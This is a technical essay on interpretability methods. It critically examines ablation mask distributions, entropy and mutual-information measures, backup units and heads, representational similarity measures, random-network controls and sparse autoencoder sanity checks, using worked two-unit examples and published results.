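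The scores varied greatly between runs. On the syntax task, 67.9% of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B were facilitating with at least one of ten random seeds, but only 1.5% were facilitating with all ten. On mathematics, the figures were 75.1% and 24.6%. *Causal Head Gating* concludes that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for the task.

The second two-unit example shows how this can happen. When either unit is enough, pushing the gates towards zero leaves one unit on, and which one depends on the run. The AMD would represent both solutions by giving 11, 10 and 01 equal probability. A single set of gates represents only one solution. Repeated runs give a rough sample of the others, but don't measure how much of the total probability each solution should have.

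A contrastive version fits gates that preserve one form of a task while disabling another. The researchers presented six word tasks, such as giving the plural of a noun, either through ten solved examples or through a written instruction. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth. With gates meant to preserve learning from examples and disable instructions, accuracy on plurals fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. With gates fitted for the opposite purpose, accuracy fell to 0% with examples, as intended, but also to 21% with instructions. The two abilities are therefore partly separable at the level of heads. The gates don't show what any head computes, and because they scale outputs towards zero, they share the AMD's dependence on zero as the replacement value.

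*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same pairs of gates to look for heads behind overconfident errors, then intervenes on those heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses distributions over masks for a different purpose. Its method, VPD, splits a model's weight matrices into simple parts and estimates each part's importance for a given token as a value g between 0 and 1. It then draws a mask value for each part between g and 1. An unimportant part can therefore be anywhere from fully off to fully on, and the model's output should hardly change.

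Testing every combination would be intractable here too, so VPD draws some masks uniformly at random and uses gradient ascent to search for others that change the output as much as possible. The AMD keeps the network's units as they are and weights masks by performance, whereas VPD adjusts the parts until the masks it allows do little harm. The adversarial search could also complement an AMD by finding a mask that turns off only supposedly irrelevant units but still ruins the task, which would reveal a dependence that the probabilities of single units had missed.

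## What entropy, mutual information and transport show about ablation masks

An AMD over the 24 task units of the ISC model assigns a probability to each of 16.8 million masks. Nam and colleagues summarise these probabilities with measures built from entropy, mutual information, KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance. Two-unit tasks are good for checking these measures because we know in advance what the network needs.

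### Unit importance and distributedness

A unit's keep probability is the total probability of the masks that leave it on. If unit i has keep probability pᵢ for a task, its marginal entropy is

$$H(m_i)=-p_i\log_2 p_i-(1-p_i)\log_2(1-p_i),$$

and its importance is 1 − H(mᵢ). Importance is 0 when the unit is on in exactly half the draws and 1 when it is always on or always off. Adding up the importance of all d units gives d − ΣH(mᵢ), which Nam and colleagues use as a measure of how distributed a task's representation is.

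The table shows both measures for four tasks. Two are from the previous section, where one required unit 1 and the other required at least one of the two units. Of the two new tasks, one requires both units and the other requires exactly one, because the units interfere when both are on. Accuracy is 0.95 if the requirement is met and 0.5 if it isn't, so the odds of a correct answer are 19 and 1.

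| The task needs | Keep probabilities | Importance | Distributedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.95, 0.50 | 0.71, 0 | 0.71 |
| Either unit | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Both units | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.56, 0.56 | 1.12 |
| Exactly one unit | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Importance works as intended when the task needs only unit 1 or both units. When either unit is enough, each has an importance of only 0.07, and the representation looks less distributed than in the task that uses a single unit. When exactly one unit must be on, both have an importance of 0, although switching either one on or off always changes whether the network succeeds.

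Part of the problem is that the entropy curve is nearly flat around 0.5, so a keep probability of 0.75 gives an importance of only 0.19. Importance also has no sign, so a unit that harms task performance and is kept in 5% of draws gets the same importance, 0.71, as one that is necessary for the task and is kept in 95%.

In the ISC model, a unit's importance correlated with its activation at 0.66, and distributedness correlated with the sum of the activations (the L1 norm of the task vector) at 0.92. Many units had high activations but low importance. Nam and colleagues correctly take this as a sign that the network doesn't strictly need those units, but we can't tell from importance alone whether the units are irrelevant or are backups for one another.

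### Backups in real networks

Removing units one at a time can make an influential unit look unimportant. An AMD avoids this known weakness by covering every combination of ablations. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders and silenced its neurons singly and in combination. Silencing neuron 0 alone had little effect on the score, but across combinations of lesions it was the most influential neuron in the network.

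Fakhar and Hilgetag measured influence with Shapley values, which come from game theory. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in performance when it switches on, if the units switch on one at a time in random order. In the two-unit tasks, a unit that is necessary by itself has a Shapley value of 0.45, the full amount by which it raises accuracy, and two mutual backups have 0.225 each. A backup gets half as much credit as a necessary unit, compared with about a tenth under unit importance.

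Shapley values don't always show how units work together either. Two units that the task needs together get 0.225 each, the same as two backups, and two units get 0 each if exactly one of them must be on. The main advantage of Shapley values over unit importance is that they add up to the performance that all the units together contribute, so each value is a share of a known total.

Mutual backups also exist in language models. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model predict a word starting with a vowel after "an". They tested all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts, with nearly all other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers switched off. The table gives the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the intact and altered models, so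 a higher value means more damage.

| Neurons removed from the group | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest neuron and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| The same two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron preserves most of the behaviour when it is the only one left in the group, with a divergence of 0.68, but removing it from the full group has little effect. The group had already passed tests of its importance on these prompts, so they don't show how common such redundancy is in the model. Shilov and colleagues also found much less redundancy in other groups. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

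Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a known set of backup attention heads in GPT-2-small. When the model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three other heads help it produce "Mary". The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one was originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads took over. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup head that does nothing in the intact model can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone.

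Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect with the three main heads in place and again without them, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. The method recovered the backups poorly when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so it depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage the removal does.

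The same idea works on an AMD without any more ablations. When either unit is enough, the masks with unit 1 off are 01 and 00, with probabilities of 0.328 and 0.017. Unit 2 is therefore on 95% of the time when unit 1 is off, which gives it a conditional importance of 0.71. When unit 1 is on, unit 2's importance is 0. The AMD therefore contains the information about backups, but the keep probabilities lose it by averaging over both cases. For the highly active, unimportant units in the ISC model, this calculation could separate backups from irrelevant units, provided the researcher conditions on the right partners.

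### The entropy drop

Nam and colleagues measure dependence between units by comparing the joint entropy of the whole mask with the sum of the marginal entropies:

$$\Delta H=1-\frac{H(m)}{\sum_i H(m_i)}.$$

The difference ΣH(mᵢ) − H(m) is called the total correlation. For two variables, it equals their mutual information, according to *Understanding interdependency through complex information sharing* (2015). The entropy drop is the total correlation divided by the sum of the marginal entropies. Nam and colleagues interpret the entropy drop as the complexity of the task representation.

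| The task needs | Sum of marginal entropies (bits) | Joint entropy (bits) | Entropy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0 |
| Either unit | 1.86 | 1.68 | 9.4% |
| Both units | 0.88 | 0.79 | 10.0% |
| Exactly one unit | 2.00 | 1.29 | 35.7% |

The drop is zero exactly when keeping a unit always multiplies the odds by the same factor, regardless of which other units are on. If only unit 1 matters, keeping it multiplies the odds by 19 whether or not unit 2 is on. If either unit is enough, keeping unit 1 multiplies the odds by 19 when unit 2 is off and by 1 when it is on.

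Mutual backups and jointly necessary units have almost the same entropy drop, even though they respond to damage in opposite ways. They differ in how often their mask entries match. Compared with independent units that have the same keep probabilities, jointly necessary units match more often and backups match less often. *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019) proposes the O-information, a signed measure that weighs redundancy against synergy (information that only a combination of variables has). But the O-information is always zero for two variables, so it can't distinguish a pair of backups from a pair of jointly necessary units.

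In the ISC model, the average entropy drop was 4.62%. Nam and colleagues conclude that the task representations are "predominantly modular", with little dependence between units. They add that this may be expected of a simple feed-forward network.

However, the entropy drop can be small even when units depend heavily on each other, because every irrelevant unit adds 1 bit to both the joint entropy and the sum of the marginal entropies. Suppose a task depends on four pairs of units, each pair needs at least one unit on, and the other 16 units are irrelevant. If masks that fail the task have negligible probability, each pair has three equally likely states, and the joint entropy is 4 log₂ 3 + 16 = 22.3 bits. Each of the eight paired units is on with probability 2/3, so the marginal entropies sum to 23.3 bits. The entropy drop is 4.3%, slightly below the ISC average, although every unit that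 the task uses has a backup. The average drop is therefore compatible both with a network in which each unit acts separately and with one full of mutual backups.

The size of the drop also depends on how the researcher turns accuracy into probability. When either unit is enough, the drop is 9.4% with odds, 0.9% with plain accuracy and 13.3% with squared odds. As the previous section explained, the data don't determine this scale, so 4.62% has no absolute meaning. It could still help compare tasks or networks whose masks have similar accuracies, if the weighting is the same.

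Some of the same researchers reached a very different conclusion about language models. In their work on causal head gating, Nam and colleagues infer from variation between random seeds that a head's role depends on the other heads, which they call low modularity. The contrast may reflect a real difference between a small network and large ones, but the two studies measured modularity differently. Mutual backups can produce the variation between seeds, as the previous section showed, and the entropy drop can easily miss these backups.

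### Entropy and the order of learning

Nam and colleagues also tested whether entropy predicts when the network learns a task. Because they had trained the network on the null task as well, they expected the first tasks it learned to push many units away from zero, and later tasks to differ from these in only a few units. Tasks learned early should then depend on more units and have lower entropy.

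They ranked the tasks by when accuracy on each first rose above zero. They then computed the rank correlation between this order and each of three properties of the trained network, and reported the absolute values.

| Measure | Correlation with learning order |
|---|---|
| Sum of marginal entropies | 0.746 |
| Joint entropy | 0.708 |
| L1 norm of the task vector | 0.573 |

Both entropies did better than the L1 norm of the activations, which counts active units whether or not the task depends on them. This supports the idea that ablation adds information. But the joint entropy, which includes dependence between units, did slightly worse than the sum of the individual units' entropies. The useful information was in the 24 keep probabilities, so this test gives no reason to compute a distribution over whole masks except to obtain them.

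Nam and colleagues found that the correlations began to fall when they raised the accuracy threshold from zero to above about 15%. They suggest that entropy reflects how the network first allocates its units and is less sensitive to how it later refines their values.

The number of true features in a task (its size) may confound the correlation between entropy and learning order. The smoothing described in the previous section gives a task with few true features a flatter AMD and therefore a higher entropy. Such a task also contributes fewer positive training examples, so the network may start to learn it later. Task size could then produce some of the correlation even if the network allocated its units the same way for every task. Measuring the correlation among tasks of similar size would test this.

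### How much a mask reveals about the task

The measures so far start from a task and ask which units it needs. Nam and colleagues also reverse the question. Suppose someone picks one of the 36 tasks at random, draws a mask from its AMD and shows you only the mask. How well could you guess the task? Bayes' rule gives the probability of each task, and the normalised mutual information is the share of the uncertainty that the mask removes:

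$$I_n(t,m)=1-\frac{H(t\mid m)}{H(t)}.$$

With 36 equally likely tasks, the uncertainty about the task, H(t), is log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits. In the ISC model, knowing the whole mask reduced this uncertainty by 82.6% on average, to 0.90 bits, which is about the uncertainty between two equally likely tasks. Knowing about a single unit reduced it by about 4.21% in most cases.

Nam and colleagues conclude that single units encode little about individual tasks and that the network relies on groups of units. They also see a form of polysemanticity, in which one unit contributes to several tasks. On their scale, 1 means that a unit encodes exactly one task, and 0 means that the unit on its own gives no information about the task.

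We can test this interpretation on a unit that clearly belongs to one task. The following calculation isn't from Nam and colleagues, but it uses only their definitions. Suppose a unit is necessary for one task, where it is always on, and irrelevant to the other 35. An irrelevant unit is still on in half of all draws. If we learn that the unit is on, the relative weights are 1 for its own task and 0.5 for each of the others, and they sum to 18.5. The probability of its own task is 1/18.5 = 0.054, up from 1/36 = 0.028, and each other task has a probability of 0.5/18.5 = 0.027. The remaining uncertainty is

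$$H(t\mid \text{on})=\tfrac{1}{18.5}\log_2 18.5+35\cdot\tfrac{0.5}{18.5}\log_2 37=5.155\text{ bits},$$

and the normalised reduction is 1 − 5.155/5.170, or about 0.3%. A unit dedicated to one task therefore gets a score close to 0 and not 1. To score 1, the unit would have to be off in every successful mask for the other 35 tasks, which means that it would have to ruin all of them.

The published formula for single units, like this calculation, counts only the masks in which the unit is on. Ordinary mutual information averages over all masks, whether the unit is on or off, which gives 0.5% for the same unit. The table extends both versions to units that several tasks need, still assuming that each unit is irrelevant to the other tasks.

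| Tasks that need the unit | Unit known to be on | Average over on and off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| 22 | 1.4% | 6.2% |
| 31 | 0.6% | 4.4% |
| 36 | 0 | 0 |

The average version of the score is highest for a unit that 22 of the 36 tasks depend on. A unit can score low because only one task depends on it or because all of them do, so a low score isn't evidence of polysemanticity.

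The units may still be polysemantic. A score of 4.21% is far too high for a unit that one task needs and the others ignore. With the average version, it fits a unit that either about 10 or about 31 tasks need. With the published version, a unit that is either necessary or irrelevant to each task can score at most 1.7%, so 4.21% would mean that the units also interfere with some tasks. Either way, the typical unit would affect several tasks. These counts are only a rough guide because real keep probabilities take many values between 0 and 1.

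A more direct approach would be to list a unit's importance for each of the 36 tasks. A unit dedicated to one task would have a single high value, and a shared unit would have several. Units that back each other up would still have low values for every task, unless the researcher conditioned on their partners.

At a typical score of 4.21% each, the 24 units' scores add up to 101%, more than the 82.6% that the whole mask provides. The gap between 4.21% and 82.6% therefore doesn't by itself show that combinations of units carry information that the units lack individually. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) describes a measure called whole-minus-sum synergy, which is positive when synergy dominates and negative when redundancy does. Here it is roughly −18 percentage points. The value is approximate because 4.21% is only a typical score and may come from the version that counts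 only masks with the unit on.

A negative value doesn't rule out synergy, since the measure is synergy minus redundancy. The 2012 paper gives an example with 1 bit of each, for which the measure is zero. Still, the two reported percentages are what one would expect if each unit provided a fraction of a bit and the fractions mostly added up. They support the claim that one needs many units to identify the task, but they aren't evidence that the units interact.

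Nam and colleagues also caution that their measure concerns whole tasks, so a unit that carries little information about the task may still encode a more specific feature that several tasks share.

### Distances between tasks

Nam and colleagues compare two tasks by computing the distance between their AMDs. For example, one task might need only unit 1 and another only unit 2. Both tasks give mask 11 a probability of 0.475 and mask 00 a probability of 0.025. Mask 10 has a probability of 0.475 for the first task and 0.025 for the second, and these values are swapped for mask 01. The optimal transport plan moves 0.45 of the probability from 10 to 01. These masks differ in two positions, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 bit flips. The symmetrised KL divergence is 0.45 × log₂ 19 = 1.91 bits.

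The task that needs only unit 1 and the task that needs exactly one unit on also differ in where they put 0.45 of the probability, but here it moves from 11 to 01, a single flip. The Wasserstein distance falls to 0.45, while the KL divergence is still 1.91 bits because it does not depend on how similar the masks are.

Both distances can exclude activations that don't matter to the tasks, which is their main advantage over comparing the task vectors directly. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.9 for one task and 0.1 for another but affects neither. The Euclidean distance between the task vectors includes this difference, but the unit is on half the time in both AMDs, so it adds nothing to the KL divergence or the Wasserstein distance.

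Nam and colleagues computed several measures for every pair of tasks in the ISC model and correlated the measures with one another. The simplest measure, mask-performance correlation (MPC), applies the same masks to two tasks and correlates their accuracies, weighting all masks equally.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance and cosine similarity | 0.89 |
| Wasserstein distance and KL divergence | 0.73 |
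| MPC and cosine similarity | 0.50 |

They interpret the 0.89 as a sign that the AMD preserves much of the structure that ordinary similarity measures find. They also note that both approaches treat certain pairs of tasks as similar, such as common expressions and synonyms.

A simpler way to understand the high correlation is to consider each unit separately. To turn one AMD into another, a transport plan has to change each unit's keep probability from p to q, which takes at least |p − q| flips on average. The Wasserstein distance is therefore at least the sum of these differences over all units, and equals it if the units are independent within each AMD. When unit 1 is compared with unit 2, the sum is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, which is the exact distance.

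If the ISC model's masks are as close to independent as Nam and colleagues believe, the Wasserstein distance between two tasks mostly compares two lists of 24 keep probabilities. As the previous section noted, those probabilities partly follow the activations, so we should expect some agreement with cosine similarity. It would be useful to rank all pairs of tasks by the simple sum of differences between their keep probabilities. If that ranking nearly matched the one from the Wasserstein distance, the transport calculation would add little in this network.

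### Choosing odds because they agree with cosine similarity

Nam and colleagues also cite the 0.89 as a reason for weighting masks by odds. This reasoning is circular, because they introduced the AMD on the grounds that activation vectors can be misleading about what a network uses, and then chose between two versions of it by how well each agrees with activation vectors. By that standard, cosine similarity itself would be the best possible measure, and every case in which the AMD corrected a misleading vector would count against the AMD.

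They defend cosine similarity as a reasonable reference for the ISC model on the grounds that the model's task representations are simple. Their evidence for this simplicity is the small entropy drop, which comes from AMDs that already use odds. Even if we accept the drop, it concerns dependence between units and doesn't show that strongly active units are the important ones. The correlation of 0.66 between activation and importance suggests only a moderate match.

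The same problem affects their explanation of MPC's lower correlation. They suggest that weighting the masks matters for "preserving representational fidelity", but fidelity here means agreement with the vector measures. MPC is computed directly from the accuracies, with no choice of weighting. Its disagreement with cosine similarity could mean it is a poor measure, perhaps because most masks damage most tasks. It could also mean tasks with similar vectors often respond differently to the same ablations, which would be the kind of finding the AMD was meant to make possible.

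The comparison with learning order is better support for odds, because the order comes from training and not from the activation vectors. However, Nam and colleagues use this comparison both to justify the weighting and as a finding about the network. Choosing the weighting on some of the ten trained networks and testing it on the rest would help. Human judgements of how similar contexts are could be another independent reference, since Nam and colleagues chose the ISC model partly because it matches them. Checking which weighting matches these judgements better would test whether the distances resemble human ones, though not whether they reflect what the network uses.

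Nam and colleagues use the name "manifold complexity" for what the entropy drop measures. They acknowledge that such quantities are abstract and hard to validate, and that connecting them to observable behaviour will take more theoretical and experimental work. All their results come from one dataset and one architecture. They chose an architecture with a separate layer for the task, which most networks lack, so that they could test the method where the representation is easy to locate. They also expect the distribution over masks to be difficult to compute for models with billions of parameters, even with sampling.

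## Testing whether a measured value explains the network

One way to test a measure is to change a network's activations without changing the function the network computes. If the measured value changes, it depends on something other than that function, so a difference in the value between two networks may not reflect a difference in what they compute.

### The same function with different numbers

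Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and any bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change, so the next layer receives the same input as before.

Suppose two ReLU units produce the vectors (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2) for four equally likely inputs. Multiplying the first unit's output by 10 turns them into (0, 0), (0, 2), (20, 0) and (20, 2).

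| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exact entropy | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Entropy with bins of width 5 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Matrix-based entropy, centred | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |

The exact entropy stays at 2 bits because there are still four different vectors. All four original vectors fall in the same bin, but after the change 0 and 20 fall in different bins. The centred vectors are (±1, ±1) before the change, with a total squared length of 4 along each axis and eigenvalue weights of 1/2 each. Afterwards they are (±10, ±1), with totals of 400 and 4 and weights of 100/101 and 1/101.

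The Wasserstein distance between the two centred sets is 9, because every vector has to move by 9 along the first axis. Their linear CKA is 0.71, although it should be 1 for two layers that do the same job. Wu and colleagues' version of SVCCA keeps only the main directions that together account for 99% of the variance. The first unit now accounts for 99.01%, so SVCCA would drop the second unit, even though the network uses it as much as before.

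The AMD doesn't change. Setting the first unit to zero removes the same contribution to the next layer in both versions, so each mask gives the same accuracy in both. This would not hold if the researcher replaced the unit's output with a fixed non-zero number. The rescaling also isn't possible in the ISC model's task layer, because its sigmoid units can't output more than 1.

### Which changes each measure survives

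The table extends the comparison to three other changes. A rotation mixes the units, and the next layer's weights undo it. An invertible map is any transformation that keeps different vectors different, and extra computation before the next layer undoes it. Relabelling swaps the vectors of two inputs, such as the cat and the dog, and nothing undoes it, so the network confuses the two inputs.

| Measure | One unit rescaled | Rotation | Invertible map | Inputs relabelled |
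|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact entropy | same | same | same | same |
| Exact I(T;Y) | same | same | same | can change |
| Binned entropy | can change | can change | can change | same |
| Matrix-based entropy | can change | same | can change | same |
| Usable information, all linear classifiers | same | same | can change | can change |
| Wasserstein distance between two sets of vectors | can change | same | can change | same |
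| Linear CKA | can change | same | can change | can change |
| Soft matching distance | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| AMD | same | can change | can change | can change |

Both sets undergo the same change for the Wasserstein distance, but only one of the two networks does for CKA and soft matching. The inputs for the AMD are tasks. Wu and colleagues also list RSA as unaffected by rotation, but they measure dissimilarity by correlating two vectors across units. That correlation subtracts each vector's average activation, which a rotation can change.

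A measure of the network's function should stay the same in the first three columns and be able to change in the last. Only the exact mutual information with the target meets both conditions, and in most deterministic networks it is at its maximum in every layer. Because it stays the same under every invertible map, it also can't show whether the next layer could easily use the information. Which changes should leave a measure unaffected therefore depends on the claim being tested. For example, Khosla and Williams wanted a measure that was sensitive to rotation because they were asking about individual neurons.

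The measures that fail can be reasonably defended on the grounds that training is more likely to produce some rescaled versions of a network than others. For instance, weight decay penalises large weights, which discourages a unit from having incoming weights ten times larger than necessary. Matrix-based entropy might therefore be comparable between networks trained in the same way. This defence is much weaker when the networks differ in weight decay, architecture or optimiser, as published language models usually do.

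### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

A high value can also come from the data or the architecture rather than from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scans found areas that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper recommends repeating an analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If b of B random copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), so 20 copies give a p-value below 0.05 if none of them scores that high.

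The paper tested linear probes this way with 100 random copies per task. When predicting the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When predicting parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The third task used Pythia-160m's representations of place names to predict the places' coordinates. The random copies for this task kept the trained token vectors and randomised the layers after them. A probe reached an R² of about 0.45 on the token vectors alone and about 0.38 after all the random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers clearly did better than those on the random copies.

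BERT's layers contain information about sentiment, but much of it is already in the words, and random layers preserve it. The comparison with guessing therefore wrongly attributes that information to training. The control tasks described earlier address a related problem, which is that a probe can memorise words.

A network trained on shuffled labels is often a stricter control than an untrained one, because its weights still grow and its vectors still separate. Diffusion spectral entropy rose in such networks much as it did in normal ones, and routing information stayed high in the wider shuffled-label networks. An untrained network barely works as a control for an AMD, because it fails at the task under nearly every mask, so the masks get similar probabilities and the distribution is almost flat. Networks trained on the ISC model's animals with shuffled features would be more informative,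 since they too would come to depend on particular units.

### Unrelated representations can look similar

Comparisons between two networks need another kind of shuffling. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffle the order of one network's inputs, so that its vector for a cat might be paired with the other network's vector for a sparrow, and recompute the similarity. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores that unrelated representations would get. They then set any unshuffled score below a high percentile of this range to zero and rescale the rest so that the maximum stays at 1.

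The shuffled scores can be far from zero. For independent Gaussian vectors with d dimensions and n inputs, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers would score about 0.09 with 100 units each and 0.80 with 4,096. Unrelated networks therefore look more alike as they get wider. A measure of shared nearest neighbours has a baseline of only k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, whatever the width, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs. Wu and colleagues left SVCCA and PWCCA out of their comparisons of brain regions because the large number of voxels relative to images had inflated the scores.

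Depth also inflates scores when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance. Researchers can correct for this by repeating the search for the best pair on the shuffled data.

Gröger and colleagues applied both corrections to the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that the representations of different networks converge as the networks grow, even when one network processes images and the other text. Convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. The representations still matched in which inputs were near neighbours, but no longer in the distances between them.

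This shuffle tests whether two representations are related at all. It can't show that training made them similar, because two untrained networks given the same images would both preserve some of the similarities between those images and could easily pass the test.

### Lengths, settings and simpler rivals

Random weights also change the lengths of a network's vectors. Many measures depend on length, so in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) drew random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. On their measures, discussed below, these networks resembled the trained ones more closely than networks with the models' starting weights did. An analyst who compares a trained network only with its starting weights could therefore mistake a change in scale for something the network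 learned. Within one network, an analyst can scale all vectors to the same length, and should check whether a single very long vector accounts for the result.

The conclusion should also hold across reasonable estimator settings, such as the number of bins, the temperature or the Sinkhorn blur, even if the measured values change. If every entropy rises with finer bins but the layers keep the same order, a claim about the order still holds. But in the ReLU study, changing the number of bins reversed the sign of a correlation after bias correction. A transport distance should also be compared with its split-half baseline.

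A complicated measure should then have to outperform a simple one. For an AMD, the obvious simple alternative is the L1 norm of the task vector, which takes almost no computation. Nam and colleagues found that the L1 norm correlates closely with the AMD's distributedness but tracks the order of learning less well than the sum of the units' entropies does. A rough calculation from their three correlations between these quantities gives the summed entropy a correlation of about 0.69 with learning order after controlling for the L1 norm. This assumes that all three are ordinary correlations from a single dataset, though the published figures may mix different kinds, and that more distributed tasks are learned earlier on both measures. The result suggests that the ablations add information beyond the L1 norm in this case, unless task size accounts for it.

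### Benchmarks with known differences

Researchers can also check similarity measures on networks whose differences are known. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 measures on networks that process graphs, text or images. Two of its six tests check whether networks with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual outputs. Three others use groups of networks that differ in how many of their training labels were random, how reliably an artificial shortcut in the input predicted the label, or how heavily the training inputs were altered. The last test checks whether layers further apart are less similar.

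The table gives results for ResNet18, an image classifier. The first and last columns are rank correlations, and the others are areas under a precision–recall curve. The area is 1 when every pair of networks from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. Random scores would give about 0.17 with five groups of five networks and about 0.44 with two groups of five.

| Measure | Output difference | Random labels | Shortcuts | Altered inputs | Layer order |
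|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| RSA | 0.12 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Shared neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| One-to-one neuron matching | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Difference in magnitude | −0.38 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.37 |

The measure in the last row compares only how large the two representations are, yet it detects random labels perfectly. A perfect score on that test is therefore weak evidence that a measure picks up anything subtle. One-to-one neuron matching, which soft matching generalises, does worse than CKA in every column. On a graph network, however, one-to-one matching detected random labels better than CKA (0.90 against 0.66). Across all tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

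Even preprocessing could change how well a measure did. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first scale both representations to the same overall size. For BERT networks trained with different shares of random labels, the version that keeps the original size scored 0.86 and the rescaled one 0.49. For output differences in a graph network, the rescaled version did better, with a correlation of 0.63 compared with −0.18.

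Klabunde and colleagues compared only final hidden layers, except in the test of layer order, and they note that they can't fully control what a network learns. None of their 24 measures is an entropy or a mutual information, but the tests would work for these too. For example, one could compute each network's matrix-based entropy and check whether differences in entropy separate the groups better than differences in magnitude do.

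Benchmarks based on model families, like the one by Wu and colleagues, have a less certain ground truth. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) acknowledges that its grouping of networks is based on human intuition and that networks from different families may sometimes converge.

In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) report the best results so far on several of the ReSi tests for language and vision. They turn a layer's similarity matrix into the probabilities of a random walk between inputs, and compare two networks after t steps of the walk. For CKA, this amounts to raising the eigenvalues of the centred similarity matrix to the power t, so a larger t gives the dominant directions even more influence. They also multiply the matrices of several layers together to compare whole networks. Both t and the choice of layers are new settings, and researchers have to fix them before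 looking at the scores to keep the test fair.

### Finding features in random networks

The clearest warnings about high scores come from research on sparse autoencoders, which are widely used to find concepts inside language models. A sparse autoencoder is a wide network that learns to rebuild a representation vector from a few active units, called latents, each ideally representing one concept. To evaluate a latent, researchers often have a language model describe when it is active and score how well the description identifies new examples that activate it.

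Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, description scores and reconstruction quality were similar for trained and random models. A random transformer still produces related vectors each time the same token appears, so a latent that is active only on the word "cat" can get a good description score without any learned computation.

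Heap and colleagues did separate trained models from random ones with an entropy that measures how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. The entropy rose with depth in trained models and tended to be lower in random ones, with latents that were active on one or a few tokens. But it was also consistently high when a trained model received random noise in place of token vectors. High entropy alone is therefore not evidence of abstract concepts, and the measure is informative only alongside both the random-model and noise-input controls.

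In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. They froze its feature directions or its activation patterns at random values, or let the directions move only slightly from their starting values, and trained the rest.

| Score | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
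| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines aren't entirely random. Even the directions that were allowed to move only slightly could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room to adapt in a space of thousands of dimensions. Still, the scores don't distinguish the learned features from ones determined largely by chance.

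In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. An entropy estimate based on a learned code, like the binary one described earlier, could have the same problem, because low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the code's bits match anything the network uses.

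### Interventions predicted in advance

The causal editing scores above show that intervening alone isn't enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) makes the same point about interchange interventions, which replace part of one input's representation with the corresponding part of another's. Researchers propose an algorithm, fit a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and check whether the outputs change as the algorithm predicts. With flexible non-linear maps, the predictions were right more than 80% of the time in networks with random weights. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently complex map always gives a perfect match.

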